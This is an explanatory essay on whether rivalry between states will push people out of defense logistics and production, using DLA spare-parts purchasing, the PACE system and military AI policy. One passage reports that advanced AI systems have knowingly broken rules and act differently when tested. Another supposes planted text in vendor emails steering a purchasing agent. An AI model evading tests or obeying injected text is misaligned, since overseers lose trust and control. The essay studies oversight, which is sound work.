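# Whether Competitive Pressure Leads States to Remove Humans from Defense Logistics and Production

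## What people do in defense supply and production

Defense logistics is buying, storing, moving and repairing what armed forces use. Defense production is making weapons, ammunition and parts, in state or private plants. Both have always needed many people, from machinists to contracting officials. Governments now give some of this work to software and robots. Some writers on AI risk expect rivalry between states to push people out altogether, because people are slow. Others answer that defense work needs vetted staff, someone to hold responsible, and equipment that works. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly exactly who does what today.

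In the United States, troops, civil servants and employees of private firms all work in defense supply and production. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys and supplies most consumables and spare parts for the US forces. According to its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 DLA Annual Report*, the agency works in more than 25 countries and buys from over 8,500 suppliers, four in five of them small businesses. Its three regional commands, in Germany, Florida and Hawaii, employ a total of 1,043 people. The buyers and warehouse staff work in other parts of the agency.

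### One spare part, from forecast to repair

Supplying a spare part for the Bradley, a tracked vehicle that carries US Army infantry, starts with an estimate. Planners at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) have to judge how many the Army will want well before it orders any, because 70% of the items the agency stocks take vendors more than six months to deliver. Estimating is hard because about 80% of the agency's five million items average no orders in a year. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports that the agency relies on five statistical methods, each using a single variable such as past demand. With these methods, it plans adequately for about 60% of items, buys too much of another 20%, and buys too little of the rest. The military services also send in forecasts, but these improve on the agency's statistics only a quarter of the time.

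Part of the trouble is that planners may see only the Army's orders, not how many parts its units use. If units use ten of a part every week but the Army orders 130 once a quarter, DLA sees four spikes in demand a year instead of steady use. The Army now shares its consumption data for Bradley parts. Bella writes that in simulations, the data raised forecast accuracy by 8% for fast-moving items but made no difference for almost 80% of items. So much of forecasting still consists of people talking to each other. In August 2025, more than 150 specialists spent five days at an Air Force base in Utah trying to match what DLA buys to what the repair shops there need (Shelton 2025).

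Bad forecasts are expensive. In fiscal 2021, the Army overstated its spare parts needs by more than $200 million and also ordered $148 million of parts it had not forecast, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD IG Report Calls for In-Depth Review of Military Services’ Spare Parts*.

The next step is the purchase. DLA placed 3.9 million orders in fiscal 2025. Its staff made about 6% of the awards by hand, and software issued the rest, mostly under existing long-term contracts. People still set up those contracts, and a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to bind the US government, is responsible for them. Inventory managers also have to catch purchases that no longer make sense. *Defense Inventory*, a 2010 review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that DLA was ordering parts it did not need, partly because inventory managers received incomplete data and efforts to change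 or cancel planned purchases had weak results.

The order then goes to a manufacturer, quite possibly a small machine shop. People there buy the metal, set up the tools, run the job and fit it around other customers' work. The number of small businesses in the US defense industry has fallen by 40% in a decade.

Someone has to check each finished part against the drawing and accept or reject it. Defective parts that pass inspection add to repair costs later. *Pentagon Must Improve Oversight of Defective Spare Parts*, an older article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes one such case. The Pentagon's inspector general had found almost $826,000 of defective parts for the C-5 transport aircraft at a Georgia air base that nobody had returned to the contractor. Inspection therefore also includes pressing suppliers for replacements.

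Warehouse workers receive the good parts, count them, shelve them and pick them when an order arrives. DLA installed new warehouse management software at five sites in fiscal 2025. Software can track stock, but someone also has to notice when a warehouse is stocking the wrong parts. *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army kept unneeded spares for the M88, the armored vehicle that tows broken-down tanks, while running short of essential ones. Drivers, loaders and fuel crews handle delivery. In fiscal 2025, DLA sent about 3,500 truckloads, worth just over $1 billion, to at least 28 countries for US forces in Europe.

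The part is delivered to a unit's workshop or to a depot, a military site that stores supplies or overhauls equipment. Mechanics there strip the vehicle, find the fault, fit the part and test the result. If the part hasn't arrived, they improvise. The DOD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that one depot, short of stock, had bought components to build a missing item itself, at a cost of $2.8 million. Planners use the mechanics' past consumption of parts to forecast demand, so a mechanic's error can distort the next forecast.

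### Why the labor matters in debates on AI risk

David Kirichenko writes in *Artificial Intelligence’s Growing Role in Modern Warfare* (War Room, US Army War College) that military robots and drones need the same care as a Bradley fighting vehicle. Even advanced machines break down, and people still repair, maintain and redeploy them.

For people who worry about losing control of AI, this dependence is a kind of safeguard. People make the chips that AI systems run on, supply the electricity and maintain the buildings, so those who object to what a system does can stop work, withhold parts or cut the power. A system with aims of its own would also have a practical reason not to harm the people it relies on. This safeguard weakens as machines take over the work.

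Defense might be among the first sectors to stop depending on human labor. Armed forces will pay for automation that works faster or keeps supply lines running under attack, even where a commercial firm would find human labor cheaper. The state is also the main customer at nearly every step, so it can demand changes along the whole supply chain.

This argument calls for some caution. AI systems would still depend on people even if depots had no mechanics, since chips and electricity come mainly from civilian industry. Staff's ability to refuse work may also be a weaker safeguard in the military than it sounds, because commanders can punish or replace those who refuse. Kirichenko, by contrast, expects human-run logistics to stay indispensable, but he bases this on the machines of 2025, so we can infer little from it about how long repair will need people.

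### Four things "removing humans" can mean

Much of the disagreement about removing humans comes from using one phrase for several changes. The table separates them, again using the Bradley part.

| What people lose | What it looks like for the spare part |
|---|---|
| Labor | Software calculates the forecast, or a robot picks the part off the shelf |
| Decisions | Software settles how many to buy and from whom |
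| Approval | The order goes out without any person's consent |
| Legal responsibility | No official and no firm has to answer for a bad order |

The safeguard described above depends mainly on human labor. A person whose only remaining job is to approve orders can still refuse one, but if the software can proceed without approval, they can no longer stop the work by staying home.

Automation can reduce people's labor while leaving their other roles in place, as a Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) project from 2024 and 2025 shows. To plan stock, the agency must estimate each vendor's lead time, the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. Its analysts trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on ten years of purchasing records. They estimated that it would cut the error in lead times by 32 days and reduce buyers' workload by 5% in the first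 year. In March 2025, headquarters planners changed 165,000 lead times based on the model's estimates.

The model did the calculations, but planners still decided which recommendations to accept and rejected some. Senior leaders had to hear the case for the new figures before they went into the system, and Bella recalls "countless late night phone calls" in the process. The project did not change contracting officers' legal authority.

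Still, the planners judged the model as a whole and argued over the exceptions rather than weighing each of the 165,000 numbers, so they exercised less judgment than if they had set every figure by hand. According to Bella, they held back because they did not yet trust the model, and no rule required them to hold back. If the model keeps doing well, the planners will probably make fewer exceptions.

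With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In purchasing, a buyer in the loop clicks to release each order, while a buyer on the loop watches a screen as the software sends them. DLA makes more than 11,000 awards a day, or about one every eight seconds around the clock. At that pace, a person on the loop sees totals and warnings but hardly ever an individual order.

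Neither arrangement guarantees human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to inspect, refuse, correct or stop what a system does. A clerk who approves every order without reading it is in the loop but provides no oversight. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticize such labels because a single weapon may require human authorization in one situation and act on its own in another. Purchasing software could likewise require a signature only above a certain price.

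### What the rules on military autonomy cover

The main rules on military autonomy concern the use of force. In the United States, the central text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded.

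Even for weapons, this requirement is looser than many people think. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It found that the policy did not require a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy.

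The Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover an unmanned cargo truck, a forecasting model, a depot robot or an AI agent that places orders. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through other software.) The Directive would apply to the truck if the Pentagon mounted a machine gun on it, but the Pentagon could remove every person from parts purchasing without triggering a review under the Directive.

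The five AI ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in 2020, and that the Directive repeats, are somewhat broader and cover the department's AI in general. Under these principles, personnel remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI, and engineers must build in a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. The principles do not prevent the department from handing labor and decisions over to AI, nor do they require a person to approve each action.

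On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the Directive and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum also directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster, ensure that fielded systems are controllable, and preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These aims could apply to supply software, but they do not specify who must approve an order.

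The argument over the update has been about weapons. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies if it rewrote the policy so quickly. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Directive to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Their wider definition is still based on selecting and engaging targets, so it would exclude a system that buys engine parts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also limit the stricter oversight they propose to AI that plays some part in the use of lethal force.

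Governments also have a shared declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States drafted and presented at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. It is not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) explains. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

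The Declaration has a much wider scope than the Directive. It covers all "military AI capabilities", according to the full text in AGORA's online archive, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), and therefore includes supply software, although it never mentions supply. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, keep them open to audit, and train users to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. They also promise safeguards against failure, such as the ability to shut a system down.

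Under the Declaration, senior officials are to oversee "high-consequence applications," which include weapons but are not limited to them. Each state can decide whether software that reorders artillery parts qualifies. The Declaration also does not require a person to approve each action. A government could let software place every order for spare parts and still keep its commitments, as long as it tested the software, trained its users, and could audit it and turn it off.

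## The argument that rivalry pushes people out, and the replies

The rules leave governments largely free to take people out of supply work, so what happens will depend mostly on what governments expect to gain and lose by it. According to the race argument, rivalry will make states cut people out of a process to gain speed, even if each would prefer not to. The argument has four steps:

1. In a conflict, the faster side wins.
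2. People are slow, so a process that waits for them is slower than one that does not.
3. Rivals will not wait.
4. Each state therefore removes people, because the alternative is to fall behind.

These steps are easiest to accept for something like missile defense, where a crew may have only minutes to respond. They need more support when applied to supply. Shipping the wrong part within an hour is no better than shipping the right part the next day, and a machine shop's delivery date depends on metal, tooling and the queue of other orders as well as on how fast its staff work. The fourth step also doesn't specify which people would be removed. A general who wants faster launches wants people out of decisions and approvals. But supply also depends on physical labor, and a military that no longer required a buyer's signature would still need machinists, loaders and mechanics.

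### Who makes the argument, and what it is about

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave an early version of the argument. In their account, AI speeds up combat, which leaves officers less time to think, so they hand more decisions to AI and combat speeds up again. They illustrate this with a story in which commanders who fear a surprise attack give machines control over retaliation, after years of promising to keep a human in the loop. A false alarm then starts a war. Their real-world examples include a Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a missile warning in 1983, and the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs cut a trillion dollars from share values in minutes. In all of these cases, people had seconds or minutes to act.

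For ordinary work, the same paper argues separately that firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that use faster and cheaper AI, just as a clothing company with manual looms could not keep up with one that had industrial looms. Neither this argument nor the one about retaliation is about depots or arms plants. This one applies more closely to a shell factory, but it is about market competition, so its strength does not depend on whether countries have enemies.

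In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come closer to discussing supply. They describe AI systems that start by writing emails and end up managing "vast supply chains beyond any human's capacity," because managers who refuse to rely on AI lose out to managers who do. That passage is about the civilian economy, but they briefly extend the point to armed forces, arguing that a force without AI would be outmatched, so governments could not remove AI once they had adopted it. They examine drones, command and hacking more closely. They want states to stop relying on Chinese drone parts and consider mass production of drones and robots nearly inevitable, but they do not discuss how many people the factories should employ. They also concede that even if an AI worked out how to build a complete missile defense, the speed of building it might still depend on the industry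 a country already had, which weakens the race argument for production.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim. They expect countries that rely on humans for defense, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. "Defense" could include supply, though they do not say so. In their chapter on the economy, they expect AI to make better and faster decisions about supply chains, and firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground.

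Two other pressures they describe fit the arms industry. Once people expect machines to take over a job, firms stop training staff for it and young people stop learning it. An arms plant that stops training machinists because it expects robots may get worse at its work before the robots arrive, and so need them more. Governments may also like AI because an AI they can control does not take bribes or build its own power base. That would appeal to any ministry with corrupt purchasing officials, whatever its rivals were doing.

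These motives, along with cost savings, make the race argument harder to test. A robot in a military warehouse is evidence for the argument only if it is there because of a rival.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to the development of AI itself. They worry that the United States and China will neglect safety as each tries to be first to build AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They mention supply only when reporting an objection from skeptics, who argue that it slows the race because even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

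The evidence that speed forces people out comes from combat, computer networks and markets, so applying it to military supply is arguing by analogy. The analogy may be a good one, but that depends on how much speed matters in supply and on the drawbacks of removing people.

### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep people in some process or remove them. A state that is faster than its rival gains *g*, and the slower state loses *g*. If both are equally fast, neither gains anything. A state that removes people also loses *f* from the failures that people would have prevented.

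Let *g* be 4 and *f* be 2. The first number in each cell is state A's result and the second is state B's.

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A removes people** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps its people, A gets 2 by removing its own and 0 by keeping them. If B removes its people, A gets −2 by removing its own and −4 by keeping them. Removal is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both remove their people and get −2, although both would have got 0 by keeping them.

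Now let *g* be 1 and leave *f* at 2.

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **A removes people** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

Here A does better by keeping people, whatever B does. In general, removing people changes a state's result by *g* − *f*, so a state gains from removing them only if *g* is larger than *f*. Which is larger can differ between a truck convoy, a purchasing office and a shell plant.

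In this game, the rival's choice makes no difference to what a state should do, which is odd for an argument about rivals who will not wait. A state should remove people if *g* is larger than *f*, even if it fully trusts its rival not to, and keep them if *g* is smaller, even after the rival has removed its own.

The rival's choice starts to matter if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps, which is plausible for a country that fears invasion. Suppose the faster state gains 1, the slower one loses 4, and *f* stays at 2. If B keeps people, A would get −1 by removing its own, so it keeps them. If B removes people, A gets −2 by doing the same and −4 by keeping its own, so it removes them. Two outcomes are now stable, one in which both states keep people and one in which both remove them. Which one they reach depends on what each believes the other will do.

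The commanders in the 2023 story seem to be in this second kind of game. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the commanders would prefer all countries to automate less, but do not trust their adversaries to refrain. In such a game, a false belief about a rival can start a race. Rendall and colleagues think something like this could happen with advanced AI, because American leaders talk as if a race were under way, while China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. So when officials cite China and Russia as reasons to automate, their beliefs matter even if those beliefs are wrong.

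States also face each other year after year, so they may be able to cooperate in keeping people. Suppose the first game is repeated every year, and each state keeps people as long as the other does but removes them for good once the other has. A state that breaks this arrangement gets 2 in the first year and −2 in every later year. If it cares about each year at least half as much as the year before, it gains nothing by breaking the arrangement.

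This only works if each state can see what the other is doing. A state can use satellites to count its rival's missile silos, but not to check whether a person read a purchase order before it went out. Rendall and colleagues write that AI in general "escapes easy counting." Supply software is probably harder to observe than most military AI because it looks like ordinary office software.

### How large the gains and losses are in supply

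The gain *g* is the value of the extra speed a state gets by removing people, which can be much smaller than the value of speed in general. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who would accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. With stakes that high, *g* outweighs almost any ordinary failure. Buying spare parts rarely involves comparable stakes, and *g* also depends heavily on how much of the lead time people account for. If a vendor needs six months to make a part, saving a week of a buyer's time shortens the wait by only about 4%.

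The two sides can also have different values of *g*. A country at war and short of workers may gain a lot from a driverless truck, while its better-supplied enemy gains little from the same truck. One state might then remove people while the other sensibly keeps them.

States have trouble finding out what *g* is. A firm that is too slow loses customers, and its managers notice. Major wars are rare, so a defense ministry can be slow for decades without learning how much that would hurt it in a war. DLA also has no competitor to take over its orders. Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who give in to the pressure to automate will eventually displace those who resist it. This describes firms in a competitive market fairly well, but states seldom disappear because their purchasing offices are slow. Governments have to act on estimates of *g*, and they may estimate too high when they are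 frightened.

The cost *f* includes wrong orders, bad parts that nobody rejects, and vehicles that sit idle as a result. It also includes losses from sending out equipment before it is ready. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko in an interview for War Room that poorly trained build-your-own drone kits flooded the Ukrainian front in 2024 and quickly failed.

More reliable AI lowers *f*. In the second table, speed was worth 1 and the loss from failures was 2, so both states kept people. If better AI cuts that loss to 0.5, removing people becomes the best choice for both states, even though speed is worth no more than before and neither state has become more hostile. A state could therefore resist automation for years and then automate because a new software release is more reliable.

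The size of the damage changes too. When both states remove people, each loses *f*. With *g* at 4, that loss is 3.9 if *f* is 3.9, but only 0.1 if *f* is 0.1. The race does the most harm when machines are just good enough to be worth using, and less as they improve. If failures were the only worry, better AI would largely solve the problem.

But *f* covers only the failures that a state suffers and takes into account. People who worry about losing control of AI also see a risk that people may one day need to stop a system and find that they no longer can. A ministry choosing warehouse software is unlikely to consider its share of that risk. More reliable software does not remove the risk and may add to it, because people who never have to step in will forget how.

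A ministry might also underestimate *f*. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them, and that the most advanced ones can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. A purchasing agent that performs well in a trial could therefore cause more trouble in use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as one of their shared assumptions. The race argument requires less, only that *f* fall below *g*, which may already have happened for some simple tasks.

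### How oversight can fade without anyone ending it

The game treats removing people as a decision. Hill and Gerras (2024), who both teach at the US Army War College, describe in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* how people can lose control while keeping their posts. They criticize the idea that a person and a machine working together will always do better than either alone.

Their argument starts with machines that produce decisions faster than people can review them. A backlog forms, and the reviewers cannot slow the machines down or get help, because everyone else is overloaded too. So they improvise, which hides the overload from the people who could fix it. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. They hide the ones they miss in their clothes, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped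 chocolates, orders the belt to run faster.

Hill and Gerras discuss three kinds of improvisation:

- People bundle many small recommendations into one approval, so they no longer know what they are approving. In practice, the human in the loop has become a human on the loop, even if the organization still uses the old name.
- They defer to the machine. An Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system that picks bombing targets, reported spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval."
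- They change the settings without permission, for example by letting the machine handle more cases alone or by having it show them less information.

*Superintelligence Strategy* similarly warns that human approval in command and hacking could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept." It recommends insisting on explicit approval for severe or escalatory actions and worrying less about approving every minor one. Hill and Gerras are more pessimistic and think that AI with the power to make lethal decisions alone is probably inevitable, though they say they take no pleasure in it. A line on War Room's page for their podcast reads, "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

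Gerras once commanded a transportation battalion, but the article is about kill chains, the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Supply differs because a buyer with too many orders can usually leave some until tomorrow, the agency can hire more buyers, and a conveyor belt can be switched off.

Still, volume can have much the same effect as speed. DLA staff make only a small share of awards by hand, but that share exceeds 230,000 a year. For most of the rest, a contracting officer who signs a long-term contract approves many later orders at once, which is a lawful and planned form of bundling. DLA's planners did much the same when they judged the lead-time model as a whole. Neither case required an enemy with a faster system, because large organizations bundle decisions when they have too many to make one by one.

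Whether this matters depends on what people do before they approve. A contracting officer can think hard about prices and limits before signing, and the later orders then carry out that judgment. A buyer may instead click through 400 orders at the end of the day without judging any of them. An agency could tell the difference by recording how long approvals take and how often people refuse, or by inserting deliberately bad orders to see who catches them.

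AI agents will make this harder. A human buyer finds vendors, compares offers, checks the specification and drafts the order, and can notice a problem at each step. If an agent does all of this and presents the result with a single button, it has bundled the decisions before the buyer sees them. This bundling is part of the design, so it happens without anyone having to improvise under pressure.

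### Does AI make human judgment more valuable?

Goldfarb, of the University of Toronto, and Lindsay, of Georgia Tech, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They set out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). A decision involves data, prediction (filling in missing information), judgment (deciding what is valuable) and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. Because prediction and judgment are used together, this should increase demand for judgment, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. The effect should be especially strong in war, where data are unreliable and people disagree about aims.

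This is a reply to the race argument for combat. It does much less for supply, because the 2020 essay puts logistics among the tasks that suit machines best. It sorts tasks by how much data they have and how easily people can define the right judgment in advance:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
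| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation of many tasks and think it most likely in logistics and administration, where peacetime bureaucracy has already imposed order. In a 2022 article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay said that people excited or frightened by killer robots should be looking at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs." They also cite the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks work well because the company has good maps and predictable traffic. These critics of automated war largely agree with the race argument that supply is moving toward automation, but they disagree about the cause. In their account, people leave mainly because good data make errors rare (a low *f* in the game), not because of rivalry.

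Military supply does not always have such good data, however. Most of the items DLA manages are seldom ordered. For those items the goal is clear but data are sparse, a combination in which Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation risky.

War would move more items into that cell. Units would use up parts at rates that peacetime records do not show. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever adversary to corrupt the data or change the problem that the AI has learned to solve. War therefore makes failures more damaging as well as making speed more valuable. A ministry that automates in peacetime because errors are rare could find them much more common when it most needs its supplies.

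Even where their argument holds, it does not mean there will be many jobs. If managers can define a judgment in advance, they make it once and software applies it to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that this gives organizations a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. A supply agency could value the judgment of its ten best buyers more than before and still dismiss all the others.

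The 2020 essay also describes AI that makes predictions and leaves the decisions to people. Current AI agents make some decisions themselves. According to Rendall and colleagues, coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI, which involves choosing what to try and reacting to the results. An AI purchasing agent could read a drawing, write to three vendors and weigh a late offer against an expensive one without anyone writing a formula for the choice. Gerras and Hill argue that military AI is poised to surpass even the most experienced commanders at making decisions. It would therefore be unwise to base the case for keeping people involved on tasks that AI cannot do.

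Authority is a better reason to keep humans involved. If two brigades both need the last spare engine, an AI agent may well propose a sensible answer, perhaps a better one than a staff officer would. The brigade that goes without will still want to appeal to someone who can overrule the decision and will answer for it. Governments can choose whether to keep such a person, however capable the software is.

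AI agents also give adversaries new ways to attack. Rendall and colleagues report extensive evidence that clever manipulation works on the most advanced systems. If an agent reads vendors' emails, an adversary could plant text in them to make the agent place a bad order. Until developers can prevent this, it adds to the risk of removing the person who would have found the email strange.

### Machines that need mechanics

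Kirichenko writes in War Room that people still have to repair military machines, drawing on Michael Kofman, who asked on a podcast what happens when autonomous systems break down. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise finds that guided weapons and unmanned vehicles create heavy new demands on training and logistics. Removing a vehicle's driver may therefore mean adding technicians at the workshop. Goldfarb and Lindsay see a similar pattern in military history, where automating one part of the work often created a need for more people in another. If replacing one driver takes two technicians, a state short of workers has made its shortage worse, although it may still prefer that the technicians work farther from the front.

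Kirichenko's further conclusion that humans will remain in control of battlefield decisions does not follow. A mechanic who replaces a robot's axle has no say in where the robot goes. Repair work keeps people employed and gives them a chance to refuse, but it does not give them control over how the robots are used.

AI agents widen this gap because they can take over much of a mechanic's diagnosis but not the physical repair. An agent can read a vehicle's fault codes, order the part and tell the mechanic which bolt to remove first.

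For physical work, this reply is stronger than the one about judgment, but how long it holds depends on how quickly robots improve. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that several major technology companies have begun building prototypes of humanoid robots for warehouses and factories, and describes these prototypes as rudimentary. Loaders will probably lose work to robots well before mechanics do, because a warehouse with flat floors and standard boxes is an easier place for a robot to work than the inside of a damaged vehicle.

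### Slow institutions

The last reply is that armed forces change too slowly for rivalry to push people out soon. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) calls for more attention in the debate to the institutions that have to use military automation. He adds in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) that the gunpowder and aviation revolutions required more than new weapons.

Supporters of the race argument accept much of this but draw a different lesson. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically and overtook it by the Second. The example shows that adoption takes time, but also that a slow adopter can lose its lead, as the race argument warns. Slow adoption protects human jobs only if every rival is slow, or if nobody thinks the faster ones are gaining much.

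The difficulty of adopting new software may protect human staff less than it used to. To install older software, an agency often had to rebuild its databases and retrain its staff. An AI agent can use the same screens, forms and email that a human buyer uses, so the agency can leave more of its systems as they are. There are still delays, because the agent needs an account on a military network and permission to spend money, and somebody has to take responsibility for its mistakes. But a government that feels threatened can settle these questions of authority much faster than it can build a factory.

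In DLA's lead-time project, the hard part was winning over senior leaders. Once they agreed, planners made the changes within a month. An agency can take years to allow a change and then make it almost at once, so a long period without visible change is weak evidence that people will keep their roles.

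## Automated purchasing at the US Defense Logistics Agency

DLA took people out of much of its routine buying two decades ago. In May 2004, it began using a program called Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation (PACE), which sent vendors requests for quotes, compared the quotes and issued purchase orders worth up to $100,000. DLA's medical buying office wrote in a 2006 guide that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer."

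The fullest public account of the program is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012), which was part of the audits Congress had ordered of spending on spare parts for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. From fiscal 2008 to fiscal 2010, DLA made 538,574 awards through PACE. Of these, 333,304 (61.9%), worth more than $1.5 billion, involved no human action between the request for quotes and the award.

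DLA staff told the auditors that the agency automated purchasing because it was short of people. A manager at its center in Columbus, Ohio, said that automating routine purchases let a limited number of contracting staff work on harder ones, such as long-term contracts. The designers also wanted to move vendors from an old electronic bulletin board to a website and to use less paper. The United States was fighting two wars at the time, but these reasons could apply equally to a civilian business.

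### How PACE placed an order

A purchase went through five steps:

1. PACE checked the request against exclusion tables, which list item numbers, supply classes, priority codes and the like. A table could keep a request out of the program altogether, or let the program collect and compare quotes but leave the award to a person.
2. If the request passed, PACE wrote a solicitation, a public request for quotes, and posted it on DLA's bidding website. It usually stayed open for 14 days.
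3. Vendors entered their quotes. PACE considered only those that accepted every term "without exception," from vendors the government had not suspended or barred.
4. PACE tested whether the price was reasonable, using the lowest price DLA had paid in the past 12 months and adjusting for quantity and time.
5. If the price passed, PACE issued the order with a contracting officer's electronic signature on it. If something failed along the way, it sent the case to a buyer.

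Orders of up to $3,000 could take a quicker route called Fast PACE, in which the program looked for a winner once the solicitation had been open for three days. The auditors' figures show how the awards divided:

| Route | Who decided | Awards, fiscal 2008–2010 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast PACE (up to $3,000) | Software | 241,891 | $199 million |
| Fully automatic (up to $100,000) | Software | 91,413 | $1.31 billion |
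| Second look | A buyer, after PACE had picked a vendor | 177,102 | $569 million |
| Buyer-assisted | A buyer | 28,085 | $115 million |

Most of the awards made without human involvement were very small, but the larger ones accounted for 87% of the money. In about a third of all cases, PACE proposed a vendor and a buyer made the final choice, usually because the program could not establish that the price was reasonable. These buyers started from the program's suggestion, which makes it easy to accept a bad one. The auditors did not publish how often buyers overruled the program.

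DLA still buys this way. Its *Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026), which sets out the terms for vendors, describes much the same process for PACE's successor. A vendor who adds even a remark to a quote loses the chance of an automated award. The software can also do simple bargaining by extending the deadline three business days and emailing the vendors still under consideration to invite better prices.

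A person must evaluate the quotes and make the award whenever DLA wants to test the first unit a vendor makes or a sample from each production lot. Jajuan Evans, a procurement analyst at DLA, told Federal News Network in 2024 that contracting officers also prepare the more critical solicitations by hand. DLA has kept people involved where a bad part would do the most damage or where the terms are complicated, which is roughly where one would expect the harm from a failure to outweigh the benefit of a faster order.

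The rules for choosing a winner fit less well with the idea that DLA automates for speed. The software ranks acceptable quotes by price alone, and a vendor can win even with a later delivery date than DLA asked for. Delivery time matters only in a tie, and only after preferences for domestic products and small businesses. Unless another filter applies, a vendor who promises a part in 180 days will beat one who promises it in 30 days and charges a dollar more. A buyer who evaluates the same quotes by hand must also consider delivery and past performance. Automation may therefore make units wait longer for parts, even though it lets DLA place orders faster.

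### Prices that nobody checked

PACE mostly worked as DLA had programmed it to. The auditors found that DLA generally applied the program's rules uniformly, and none of the error rates in their tests of its records exceeded 0.5%. The auditors objected to one of the rules and to how little DLA did to check the results.

The rule set how far a price could exceed past prices before PACE sent the case to a buyer. DLA used the same percentage for every fully automatic award over $3,000. On a $90,000 item, this allowed an increase of $22,500. More than 10,800 of the awards were for over $30,000 each, totaling about $590 million. The auditors wanted tighter limits on expensive orders. They found that DLA could not be sure it had avoided overpaying, but they did not establish that it had overpaid.

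DLA's own price reviews would have been the place to find out, but its three buying centers handled them differently:

- The aviation center in Richmond, Virginia, chose which purchases to review mainly by dollar value. One month's sample, from September 2010, contained no PACE awards at all.
- The troop support center in Philadelphia left it to chance. In 50 of its reports, 27 of the 671 awards that staff had reviewed came from PACE.
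- The Columbus center did review PACE awards every month, but compared unit prices without allowing for the quantity in each order. In one review, PACE awards cost 80% more than the purchases its analyst compared them with, and the center still reported no significant overpricing.

The auditors thought the 80% figure was probably wrong because the comparison behind it was flawed. They were bothered that the Columbus reviewers had called some prices unreasonable but suggested no corrective action.

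A badly chosen percentage in PACE applied to tens of thousands of orders, whereas a human buyer misjudges prices one order at a time. A mistake in the software is also easier to fix, because getting several hundred buyers to change their habits would take much longer. DLA accepted the criticism and upgraded the software in December 2011 so that each supply chain could set its own percentage. It planned to add different limits for different price ranges in April 2012. But somebody has to notice that the setting is wrong, and from 2008 to 2010 DLA had automated the buying without setting up reviews of it.

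### Who signed the contracts?

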